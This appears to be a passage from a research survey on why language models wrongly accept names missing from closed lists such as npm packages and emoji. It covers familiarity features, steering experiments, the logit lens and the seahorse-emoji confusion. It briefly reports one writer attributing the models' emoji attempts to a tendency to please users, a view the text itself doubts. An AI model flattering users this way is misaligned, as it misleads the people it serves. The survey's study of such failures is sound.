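Guo and Li's theorem concerns only the memory that a model devotes to the list. They give two reasons why this memory may be small. Common training methods discourage memorisation, because a model that memorises its examples often does worse on new ones. Grammar and other general patterns also compete with individual facts for space, and learning a pattern usually improves far more predictions than learning a single fact.

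Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, demonstrated this competition by mixing invented biographies with ordinary web text. A 70-million-parameter model remembered almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 20% of the training text, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. It began to remember them steadily only when their share exceeded 30%. A 410-million-parameter model, trained on 1.28 million biographies, remembered almost nothing when their share was 30% but recalled 80% of the facts at 40%.

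Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack, because a model uses its limited capacity where it reduces prediction error most. When biographies make up less than a certain share of the training data, using capacity for web text always reduces error more, so training for longer hardly helps the model learn them. Using fewer biographies does help, because each one then appears more often. The required share is also smaller for larger models. The emoji list is short and people use many of its members constantly, so it should be much easier to learn than the millions of names on npm.

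Memorising arbitrary facts also gets harder when there are more rules to learn. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on individual facts, such as that Bob is Alice's father and Carol is Bob's mother, and on facts that follow from them by a rule, such as that Carol is Alice's grandmother. They set the cutoff so that each model accepted every true fact, then counted how many false individual facts it accepted. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more of these than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256, although the number of training facts was the same. Larger models accepted fewer, and some accepted none. A package registry similarly has naming conventions to learn and individual names to memorise.

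Model size also matters for obscure facts outside such artificial tests. Li (2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) tested models on factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of size. Newer models were not detectably better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved greatly at reasoning. But the test measures only whether models recall true answers, and a model could recall more members without getting better at rejecting non-members.

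Guo and Li's theorem treats all members as equally important, but real training does not. If a model picked package names at random from those it gives the same confidence as members, nearly all of them would be invented. In Churilov's test, only about 4 to 5% of package mentions were invented. Programmers mention some packages constantly, so a model can store much more about these than about the rest. A high confidence cutoff can separate famous packages from invented ones, but it would also reject many obscure real packages.

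*Cram Less to Fit More* reports that when the facts in the training data exceed a model's capacity, the model stores fewer of them than it has room for. The loss is greater when some facts appear much more often than others, as is true of package names.

### Lists that follow patterns

The calculations so far assume that members are scattered at random among the plausible strings, but real package names follow conventions. *Partitioned Learned Bloom Filter* (2020) points out that the usual minimum for memory applies only to a filter that might have to store any possible set. If members share features, a trained model can reject many non-members without storing anything about them individually. For example, a model can learn what malicious web addresses tend to look like and pass only the uncertain cases to an ordinary Bloom filter.

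Suppose that naming conventions rule out all but a billion of the trillion possible package names. Storing the exact list then takes 11.6 bits per name instead of 21.6. But rejecting 99% of the non-members among the remaining billion still takes 6.6 bits per name. The conventions don't help here, because plausible non-members are by definition the ones they allow. In the ISBN experiment, the false numbers shared the most obvious features of real ones, and the models came no closer to the theoretical minimum than they did with random numbers.

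*A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) explains that the error rate of a filter that relies on patterns depends on which items people ask about. An ordinary Bloom filter accepts about the same share of any group of non-members, because its hash functions send similar names to unrelated positions. A language model may reject nearly all random strings and still accept many plausible non-members like `@ember/service`.

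Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, found a related effect in GPT-2. Some of its attention heads, the components that compare tokens in a text, appear to test whether a token has occurred before. They produced false matches more often for tokens that the model represents as similar to earlier ones. These heads check the input text, not a list learned in training, but their errors also concentrate near real members.

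Patterns help most when nearly everything that fits them is a member, because a model can then store just the exceptions. If an act has sections numbered from 1 to 200 and six are missing, specifying those six takes only 36 bits. Someone who can think of 20 sea animals needs only 14 bits to remember which five have no emoji. Guo and Li's theorem does not cover such cases, since it requires members to be rare. Storing the exceptions takes hardly any memory, but a learner can seldom identify them from ordinary text.

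## Where in the network, and when in training, do members and non-members come apart?

A language model is a stack of *layers*. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and each layer adds to those numbers and passes the result on. Guo and Li trained their models to score membership directly, which ordinary training does not do. Ordinary models still produce different activations for real and invented names. The difference emerges in the early and middle layers, once the model has read the whole name. In small models, it appears during training at the same time as confident false answers. But it mainly reflects how familiar the name is, and names that aren't on the list can also be familiar.

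### Words and invented words

A rare word may reach a model as several tokens, such as *un*, *h* and *appiness* for *unhappiness*. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model puts these tokens back together. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and shuffled the tokens to make invented words, keeping each token in a position where it normally occurs, so *ing* stayed at the end. They recorded the activations of Llama 2 7B at the last token of each word.

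The test for a difference used a *probe*, a simple program that predicts a property from activations. It classified each new word by the four most similar words with known labels. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% in layer 13 of 32, and fell slightly after layer 20. Three other models showed the same pattern.

For words of three or more tokens, the probe reached only 61% at the second-to-last token, so the signal depends on the complete word and not just on pieces that often occur together.

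The probe tended to reject rare words, such as *Unitarianism*, and to accept invented ones that resemble real words, such as *nonwith*. A cutoff on output probabilities fails in the same two ways.

Kaplan and colleagues argue that models have an *inner lexicon* of whole words, including words that the tokenizer splits. They inserted the activations from a word's last token into a prompt and asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from the best layers, Llama 2 wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed no matter which layer the activations came from, so the lexicon probably has gaps.

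If a model recognises a name only at its last token, it can't identify an invented name as unfamiliar until it has written the whole name. This may partly explain why the models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could often identify their own invented package names.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A probe can only look for a property that researchers have already labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks activations into reusable parts without any labels. It takes a model's activations x at one token, which in Gemma 2 2B are 2,304 numbers, and converts them into a much longer list of values a₁, a₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Each value has a fixed direction d, and together they approximately restore the original:

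x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here b is a constant. Training the autoencoder means minimising

(size of the error in x)² + λ × (number of non-zero values)

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises using many directions at once. Because only a few directions can be active for any token, each often corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers call such directions *features*.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models in three steps:

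1. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about them, such as a player's birthplace.
2. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest.
3. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, at the name's last token. They ranked features by their worst result across the four types of name, so a feature that worked only for films scored badly.

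The best features separated members from non-members well for all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation increased up to about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Llama 3.1 8B also had its best features in the middle layers.

The top known-entity feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and *Yellow Submarine*. The top unknown-entity feature was active on *20 Angry Men*, *Turquoise Submarine* and *Michael Joordan*. These altered names are plausible non-members that a model would misclassify as known if it relied only on their familiar parts. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the features classify such names correctly.

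The features might just reflect how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activity and the token's probability. These low correlations are weaker evidence against that explanation than they seem, because the features were active on only 0.2 to 2.6% of tokens. A feature that is nearly always zero can hardly correlate strongly with a probability that varies at every token.

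Signs that an answer will be wrong seem to appear mainly in the later layers of the network. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how far the features of correct and false answers in Gemma 2 9B lay from the average for correct answers. The gap between the two groups was negligible in the early layers and largest in the late ones. Activations tend to be larger in later layers, which may explain part of the increase.

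### Steering a model to decline or invent

Researchers can test whether a feature affects behaviour by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline to answer almost every time, and it also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.

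Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown, but with this direction added it invented an answer. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

The added directions were about twice as large as the activations, so the experiment shows what the features can do when strongly amplified. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

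The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google trained it to decline questions. The features therefore seem to arise in pretraining, and post-training connects them to refusals.

The known-entity and unknown-entity directions also affect recall. When Gemma 2 2B answers a question about a name, attention heads in layers 18 and 20 attend to the name and extract facts about it. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the heads raise the probability of words such as *NBA* and *Clippers*. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

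Ferrando and colleagues compared these effects with those of ten random features. The top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of them in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best feature in Gemma 2 9B reduced it significantly more than nine of them.

When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering changed these answers only a little, so a model's statements about its own knowledge may be a poor guide to its internal signals.

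### Declining by default

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked which sport is played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, and it apologised and declined to answer. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this response. These features appear to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

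When the question was about a famous person, Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers then artificially activated the known-answer features for the question about Michael Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport.

This account is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above the features' normal activity.

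The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper by other people. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them enough made the model decline. It declined without any intervention when asked the same about a less famous researcher.

A familiar prefix might have a similar effect on package names. Ember is well known, so `@ember/` could suppress the default refusal even if the rest of the name is invented. Testing this would require comparing the features' activity on two groups of invented names, one with famous prefixes and one with obscure prefixes.

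### Signals that do not control the answer

A model may have a clear internal signal and still rarely decline to answer. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models of the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, who various famous, obscure and invented athletes were. Probes separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in all four models, but in 2,520 answers the models declined only twice and hedged once.

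The models also made factual errors about familiar athletes. Even under lenient marking, the smallest model got all five sampled answers right for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest did so for 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented achievements.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, report a similar gap between detection and control in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onwards, their probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. But amplifying a feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not make the model decline more often. Adding the average difference between the activations for invented and real names made it invent more.

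This seems to contradict the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues, who used the same model. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature in layer 22, which is too late to affect the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract facts about a name.

Galeone and colleagues also compared a direction for detecting invented names with one for declining. They measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.12, and almost exactly the same in the base model, so they conclude that the gap arises in pretraining. But they built both directions from the model's output weights for hand-picked words, such as "Unfortunately" and "cannot". The match between the two models may therefore show only that post-training hardly changed the weights for those words.

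*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides newer evidence that familiarity can control refusals. Steering Gemma 4 12B away from familiarity raised its refusal rate on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it towards familiarity lowered the rate on unknown names from 73% to zero. Without steering, the familiarity score hardly predicted which unknown names the model would decline to answer about, although probes on late layers could predict this. Familiarity therefore seems to be one influence on a decision that the model completes later in the network.

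### Familiarity and existence

Ferrando and colleagues took all the names in their main dataset from Wikidata, so the "unknown" players, films, cities and songs were real too. Because they selected features by what the model could recall, the features measure familiarity, not existence:

| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| On the list | flag of England emoji | lighthouse emoji, if training ended before its release |
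| Not on the list | seahorse emoji | *doltanserin* |

A familiarity signal separates the columns of this table, and a membership test has to separate the rows.

Ferrando and colleagues tested models on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Depending on the model, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53 to 76% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6 to 22%. All the songs exist, so a program that treated the unknown-entity feature as a sign of non-existence would wrongly reject most of them. The known-entity feature may have been active on some titles because they reuse common phrases or the names of older songs.

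The Bielik experiment compares obscure real names with invented ones directly. Besides training probes, Brzezinka measured how far a layer's activity is concentrated in a few neurons, on the idea that recall might involve fewer neurons than guessing. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ²/(a₁² + a₂² + …), and one measure of concentration is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

This sum is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 1/100 if 100 neurons share it equally. A second measure used the entropy of the same shares. The table gives the better result for each model, as the chance that the measure ranks a random pair of athletes from the two groups correctly. Guessing would give 0.5:

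| Model | Famous or obscure | Famous or invented | Obscure or invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Bielik 7B | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The models distinguished famous athletes from obscure ones at least as well as from invented ones. The results in the last column, which matter most for a closed list, are much weaker. They may also overstate the difference, because Brzezinka reports the best layer for each model. When he shuffled the labels for famous and invented athletes and again picked the best layer, one shuffle in twenty reached about 0.70. By that standard, the smallest model's result could be due to chance.

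Trained probes were better at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, at 0.82 to 0.91, but still made many errors. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that rejects 90% of invented names also rejects about half of the obscure real ones at 0.82, and about a quarter at 0.91. This overlap is consistent with Jung and Gonen's finding that models abstain similarly on rare and invented items.

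Some of the remaining difference may come from the spelling of the invented names, since a name like Norlandia or Karvistan may contain unusual tokens. In the experiment by Galeone and colleagues, the size of a name's representation before any layer had processed it identified invented names with 83% accuracy.

The same problem affects a result that at first looks like a signal of existence. In his larger study, Brzezinka tested twelve models on 240 invented Polish names and 1,200 real ones divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views. In the models with extensive training on Polish, familiarity scores rose with popularity (correlations of 0.28 to 0.57). In Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, they hardly rose (correlations of at most 0.11), but probes still separated real names from invented ones.

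The probe's signal differs between real and invented names but does not vary with popularity, as one would expect if the model represented existence, but the probe may instead have learned what invented names look like. Qwen3 14B answered correctly only 16% of the time about even the most popular names, so it is unlikely to know which of the obscure ones are real. Brzezinka matched the real and invented names for length in tokens, but other traces of how he made the invented ones could remain.

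Familiar non-members would be a better test, because a model couldn't reject them simply for being unfamiliar. For example, a model can recall many facts about Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a suitable distinction between fictional entities, which models have probably read about, and newly invented ones.

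A name can be missing from a closed list but still be familiar to the model because people often write it. For example, `@ember/service` is a module but not an npm package. A known-entity feature could well be active on it, and correctly, since the model can recall what the module does. But that activity cannot show whether npm has a package of that name.

### When the difference appears in training

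To find out when models learn to tell familiar names from new ones, researchers can follow a model through training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and a university. The researchers tested recall with sentences that the model had not seen about the same people. Learning had three phases:

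1. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was in the whole population. It might learn, for example, how many people attended each university.
2. Performance then stayed level, as if the model knew nothing about individuals. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. The model began to learn which attributes belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that connect a person's name with the relevant attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

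In the first two phases, the model could treat people from its training data and new people alike, because it used only population statistics, which are the best possible basis for an answer about a new person. In the third phase, the model began to recall facts about people it had seen and, at the same time, to make confident false predictions about new people.

Learning about some people can make a model worse at predicting facts about others, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 300 equally common universities. A model that gives each a probability of 1/300 has a log-loss of 5.7 when predicting a new person's university. If it instead gives one wrong university 90% and divides the rest equally among the others, its log-loss is 8.0.

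The model was still less confident about new people than about those in its training data. Recall, false confidence about new people, and a usable difference in confidence between the two groups therefore appeared together. This agrees only partly with Guo and Li's theorem, in which some non-members get exactly the same confidence as members. But the theorem is about judging membership, and these models never had to decide whether a person was in the data.

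When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, probably because the model could develop its attention patterns on the common cases. But it then learned more slowly about the rare ones. Training worked best when it started with a subset of people and added the others later. Some package names also appear much more often than others, so a model might learn to recall famous packages long before it can recognise most of the registry.

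These models had only 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies. Evidence from models trained on ordinary text is less direct. Brzezinka compared two base models with versions that had further training on Polish text. The correlation between familiarity scores and the popularity of Polish names rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in one pair and from 0.10 to 0.28 in the other. More training on a subject therefore seems to make familiarity scores more fine-grained. The comparison covers only the start and end of the extra training, so it cannot show whether false confidence increased at the same time.

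### Adding new items later

Lists keep growing after a model's training ends, and developers might try to add the new members by fine-tuning, or training the finished model further on a smaller set of texts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biographies of new people, in the first few hundred steps the models' recall of the original people collapsed and they learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the models forget more about the original ones.

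The models learned the new facts with longer training. Mixing in the original biographies restored some of the lost knowledge but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on some of the original people caused no such damage, so the damage came from the new names.

The attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning, which suggests that the models could still look up a person's name but had overwritten what they stored about it. A very small network with no attention lost what it had stored in much the same way. Zucchet and colleagues also attribute the slow start to the model's overconfident predictions about new people, which it first has to unlearn.

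If larger models behave similarly, teaching a model this year's emoji by fine-tuning alone could weaken its memory of older ones. Including the whole list in the new training data would reduce the risk, which is easy for a few thousand emoji but hard for the 4.2 million names on npm.

### Looking for the edge of a list

All of these experiments test one name at a time. To represent a list as closed, a model would also need a signal that it has seen every member and that any other name, however familiar, must therefore be a non-member. None of the experiments tests for such a signal, and the features that Ferrando and colleagues found could all exist without one.

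Researchers could look for a representation of completeness by comparing invented members of lists a model knows in full with invented members of lists it knows only in part. Most models can probably name all the planets in the solar system, but not all the villages in Poland. A model that represents completeness should treat an invented planet as non-existent and an invented village as unknown, even if the two names are equally unfamiliar. The activations would have to predict this difference for new lists too, since a model could have learned from its training text that there are only eight planets.

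Training small models from scratch would give more control. Researchers could train two models on the same 1,000 names, but include a statement that the list is complete in only one model's training data. Each name would be equally familiar to both models, so any difference in how they process names missing from the list would have to come from that statement.

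## Why do models keep trying to write a seahorse emoji?

The seahorse emoji does not exist, but many people have written about it, so a model's known-entity features could respond to it as they do to real emoji. On 6 September 2025, a user on X posted a long, confused answer about it from ChatGPT, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a small test prompted by the post. Other people asked the same question and got similar answers.

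Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire* includes an answer in which GPT-5 wrote that the emoji exists, followed by a tropical fish, a string of other animals, a unicorn, a retraction of the unicorn, and a dragon. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a unicorn, then a wave and an apology, but its answer still stated that the emoji exists. Gemini and Meta AI correctly answered that there was none, according to heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*.

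Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji* records later answers, from sessions in which several models vote on a question:

| Model | Does the emoji exist? | What it wrote as the seahorse | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | fish, unicorn, dragon and others | Tangermann |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | unicorn, wave | Tangermann |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | long-necked dinosaur | SeahorseBench |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | yes, then no | unicorn | SeahorseBench |
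| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes, then probably not | squid | Opper |
| Grok 4.20 | yes | a code number | Opper |
| GPT-5.4 | no | nothing | Opper |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | no | nothing | Opper |

Most rows are based on one or two answers, and the same model can answer differently the next time. In Opper's *type the seahorse emoji and then answer yes if you did it*, one run of GPT-5 wrote a unicorn and answered yes, while another answered that it had not typed a seahorse. Answers can also change with the wording of the prompt. Kimi K2.5 told Opper that there is no seahorse emoji and listed the squid among the sea animals that do have one. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, where one of the options was to present the seahorse emoji, the same model chose that option and presented a squid.

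The newest models in these records date from early 2026. They mostly answer correctly, but their training data could include discussions of the seahorse emoji. Gemini and Meta AI already mentioned a blog post about it when heise asked them. A correct answer from a leading model of late 2026 would therefore not show that the model had become better at judging other missing emoji.

### The logit lens

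In the blog post *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, the AI researcher Theia Vogel used a technique called the *logit lens* to examine what happens inside a model before it writes the wrong emoji.

To predict the next token, a model compares its final activations x with a stored list of numbers w for each token t in its vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score, or *logit*. The model then converts the scores into probabilities:

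P(t) = e^(x·wₜ) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

The logit lens applies this last step to activations from earlier layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. The post *interpreting GPT* introduced it on GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When the text broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction in earlier layers was a continuation that would give *autoreceptor*, and in later layers it was the one for the correct word, *autoregressive*. Predictions usually improved gradually and were often close to the final output well before the last layer.

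The lens shows only which next token a layer's activations would predict. In another example from the post, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word *plasma*. The word appeared in the lens only at the very last layers, though the model must have carried the information through the earlier ones. The lens also depends on early and late layers using similar representations. According to *Foundation Model Engineering*, it produces meaningless results on the models BLOOM and Pythia.

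### The nearest existing emoji

Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, reports Vogel's finding that the activations in the late layers combine "seahorse" with "emoji". *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes the reasoning behind this, which it credits to Brian Huang. To write "hello", a model needs activations that match the stored numbers for "hello". To write an animal emoji, it needs activations that match that emoji, and in practice these resemble the animal's meaning plus "emoji". The last step finds a match for a horse but not for a seahorse, so the model writes whichever option scores highest.

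A small invented example shows why the result carries no warning. Suppose that activations have just three entries, for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji", and that all three are 1 when the model is about to write the seahorse:

| Output | Stored numbers | Score | Probability if a seahorse emoji existed | Probability without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seahorse emoji | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 53% | – |
| tropical fish emoji | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 20% | 42% |
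| horse emoji | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 20% | 42% |
| pizza emoji | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 7% | 16% |

The probabilities must add up to one, so the fish and horse emoji get most of the probability that the seahorse would have had. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering every score by ten would leave them unchanged. A poor match for everything can therefore produce the same probabilities as a good match for several things. The model can still write a word such as "actually" instead of an emoji, but an emoji is more likely after "the seahorse emoji is".

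Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a competing explanation by a user named van der Meulen, in which the model splits "seahorse" into the tokens "sea" and "horse", and "sea" leads it to the tropical fish emoji. Other research makes the split seem less important. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues argue that models merge the tokens of a word into a single meaning in their early layers, as Kaplan and colleagues also found. Models also frequently produce the unicorn emoji, which fits both explanations because a seahorse resembles a horse in shape as well as name.

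The evidence from inside models is narrow. Spicker lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 as the models in Vogel's analysis, but only Llama 3 has public weights, which the logit lens requires. The claim that the other models combine "seahorse" and "emoji" in the same way is inferred from their similar answers. Reading activations also doesn't show that they cause the error. A researcher could test this by removing the "horse" part from the activations. If the activations do cause the error, the model should stop writing unicorns but still write fish.

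### Emoji as bytes

Spicker attributes the failure to the lack of a seahorse token. But many real emoji have no token of their own either, and models write them without difficulty. Computers store most single-character emoji as four *bytes*, numbers from 0 to 255 that programmers usually write as two characters each:

| Emoji | Bytes |
|---|---|
| tropical fish | F0 9F 90 A0 |
| horse face | F0 9F 90 B4 |
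| unicorn | F0 9F A6 84 |

A model may write a common emoji as one token and a rarer one as several tokens, each representing one or more of the emoji's bytes. But no sequence of bytes encodes a seahorse emoji.

The "nearest emoji" can therefore be the result of several choices. The fish and horse emoji share their first three bytes, F0 9F 90, so a model that builds them piece by piece can write those bytes before either one is selected. Exactly 64 characters begin with these bytes, and all are emoji of animals or of things like shells and paw prints, so any valid fourth byte completes an existing emoji.

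Unassigned codes exist elsewhere, and a model could in principle write one, which a phone would show as an empty box. This is unlikely, because such codes hardly ever occur in training text.

### Reading the mistake

After a model writes a unicorn emoji following "the seahorse emoji is", it has to continue text that contains an obvious mistake. Such text often continues with a correction.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identified a direction in the activations of Qwen3-4B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that is related to noticing mistakes in reasoning. The logit lens maps this direction to words such as "Wait" and "Nope", and strengthening it made the models detect more errors. The experiments did not involve emoji, but the seahorse answers contain the same words where the model rejects an emoji it has just written.

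When a model corrects itself, it usually rejects only the symbol it just wrote. "No, that's a unicorn" still implies that the right emoji exists, so the next attempt starts from the same combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". The emoji already rejected become less likely, and the substitutes get stranger. Artificial Analysis published an answer that went through dozens of emoji and ended with a joke about an infinite loop. By then the model was probably continuing a comic text more than trying to produce the right emoji.

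Similar loops occur with facts that have a right answer. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models to list things such as the episodes of *The Wire*. With reasoning turned on, the 31-billion-parameter model got stuck in five of eight attempts. In one kind of loop, it kept naming an episode and rejecting it. Small changes to the models' weights reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers to new prompts and random seeds. But when the two larger models could write for longer, many of the remaining failures were cycles of self-correction about facts they could not recall. Lazaridis and colleagues call this *doom looping*. Recalling the correct episode could end such a cycle, but the seahorse cycle can end correctly only if the model stops assuming that the emoji exists.

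Some models do stop trying. Mistral Small wrote only one unicorn emoji before saying that there was no seahorse emoji, and ChatGPT eventually said the same in heise's example. This is hard to reconcile with Spicker's view that the model's knowledge is correct and it lacks only a means of output. The models with correct knowledge said that there was no such emoji and did not try to write one.

Tangermann attributes these attempts to a tendency to please the user. That may contribute when someone asks a model to type the emoji, but a neutral question about whether it exists gives little hint of which answer the user would prefer.

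### Shared memories or a shared guess

A model tries to write a seahorse emoji only because it first accepts that one exists, and the mechanism that produces the wrong emoji does not explain this belief. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel, who suggests two reasons for it. Many people believe the emoji exists, so models may have learned this from their writing. Alternatively, both people and models may have generalised from the many sea animals that do have an emoji. The Tolerance Principle describes one way this generalisation could happen. Unicode rejected a proposal for a seahorse emoji in 2018, so training text may also contain discussions of the proposal.

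People call this kind of false memory a *Mandela effect*. The paranormal researcher Fiona Broome coined the term in 2009, according to *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026). She and hundreds of others remembered Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he was still alive. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) draws on research into a visual version of the effect, in which many people misremember the same specific thing.

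Psychologists can also produce false memories by suggestion. *Face/Off* reports experiments in which participants readily came to remember film remakes that never existed, and a written description worked about as well as a fake video. The wording of a question alone can distort a memory. *Visual memory* describes a classic study in which people watched films of car crashes. They estimated the speed at 32 miles per hour when asked how fast the cars were going when they "contacted" each other, and 41 when the word was "smashed". Asking people whether they remember the seahorse emoji could have a similar effect. Some people may also correctly remember a seahorse picture, since chat apps have stickers that are not Unicode emoji.

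Both explanations can be true at once. If people guessed that the emoji existed and wrote about it as a memory, models could have learned the claim from them and also found it plausible for the same reason people did. But the details models add differ. Grok 4.20 dated the emoji to 2017, GPT-5 in another Opper session to 2018, and Claude Opus 4.5 to 2020, so the models seem to have made up the dates.

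The simplest way to separate the explanations is to ask a model about other sea animals that have no emoji, such as the walrus and the manta ray. Researchers could use a model with public training data and count how often people claim in that data that each emoji exists. If the model makes the error about equally often for all the animals, generalisation is enough to explain it. If the errors are mainly about the seahorse, and the data contains many more claims about the seahorse emoji, people's memories are the more likely source.

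As with invented package names, a stronger test would be to retrain the model on text that never mentions a seahorse emoji. If the model still treated the emoji as real, researchers could also remove some real sea-animal emoji from the training text, which should make the error less likely if the model had generalised from them.

### Substitution and invention

When a list's members are fixed symbols, as with emoji, a model that tries to write a missing one, such as the seahorse, substitutes a real member. If the members are strings that the model can compose, as with `@ember/service`, it invents the missing member instead.

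A model can write out the full sequence for an emoji outside the standard set, such as a Californian flag. With the seahorse, the error differs depending on whether the model gives a picture or a code number. GPT-5 told Opper that the seahorse has the code U+1F99F, which belongs to the mosquito. An invented code, like a wrong section number in a law, often belongs to something real.

The two errors need different checks. Looking up `@ember/service` in the registry shows that the name was invented, but a unicorn is a real emoji, so that error can be caught only by comparing the emoji with what the user asked for. The model can often make this comparison itself once the unicorn is in the text, which is why it starts to correct itself. An invented package name matches the request, so nothing in the answer prompts a correction.

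The contrast is only a tendency, because models can also substitute a real item when the answer is a composed string. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations, one answer was mostly correct up to number 47 and then gave Volans, a real constellation, for all 41 remaining entries. The model could have made up Latin names for those entries, but it had started repeating the same name.

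Blocking a correct string can instead lead a model to produce one that does not exist. In another experiment, the researchers used a setting that makes a model less likely to repeat itself. A Gemma model writing a program in Rust had already used the real command `writeln!`, so the setting made it less likely to write that command again. The model wrote `writable!` instead, which does not exist. Because command names are spelled with letters, the nearest alternative to a blocked name can be a new one, whereas the nearest alternative to a missing emoji is nearly always another existing emoji.

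## What keeps a model to the list?

Developers can keep the list in a separate program that informs or checks the model's answers, build it into the step that selects each token, or train the model on it. A trained model accepts fewer items that aren't on the list, but it still accepts some. The other two methods depend on the quality of the list.

### Looking names up

The simplest remedy is a lookup. A program extracts the package names from an answer, removes modules that come with the programming language, converts import names such as `PIL` to package names, and checks the rest against the registry. It also has to distinguish a missing package from a failed request. In his November 2026 revision, Churilov counted a name as absent only if two separate registry interfaces reported it missing in two rounds of checks at least 12 hours apart. After a timeout or server error, he classed the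 name as unknown.

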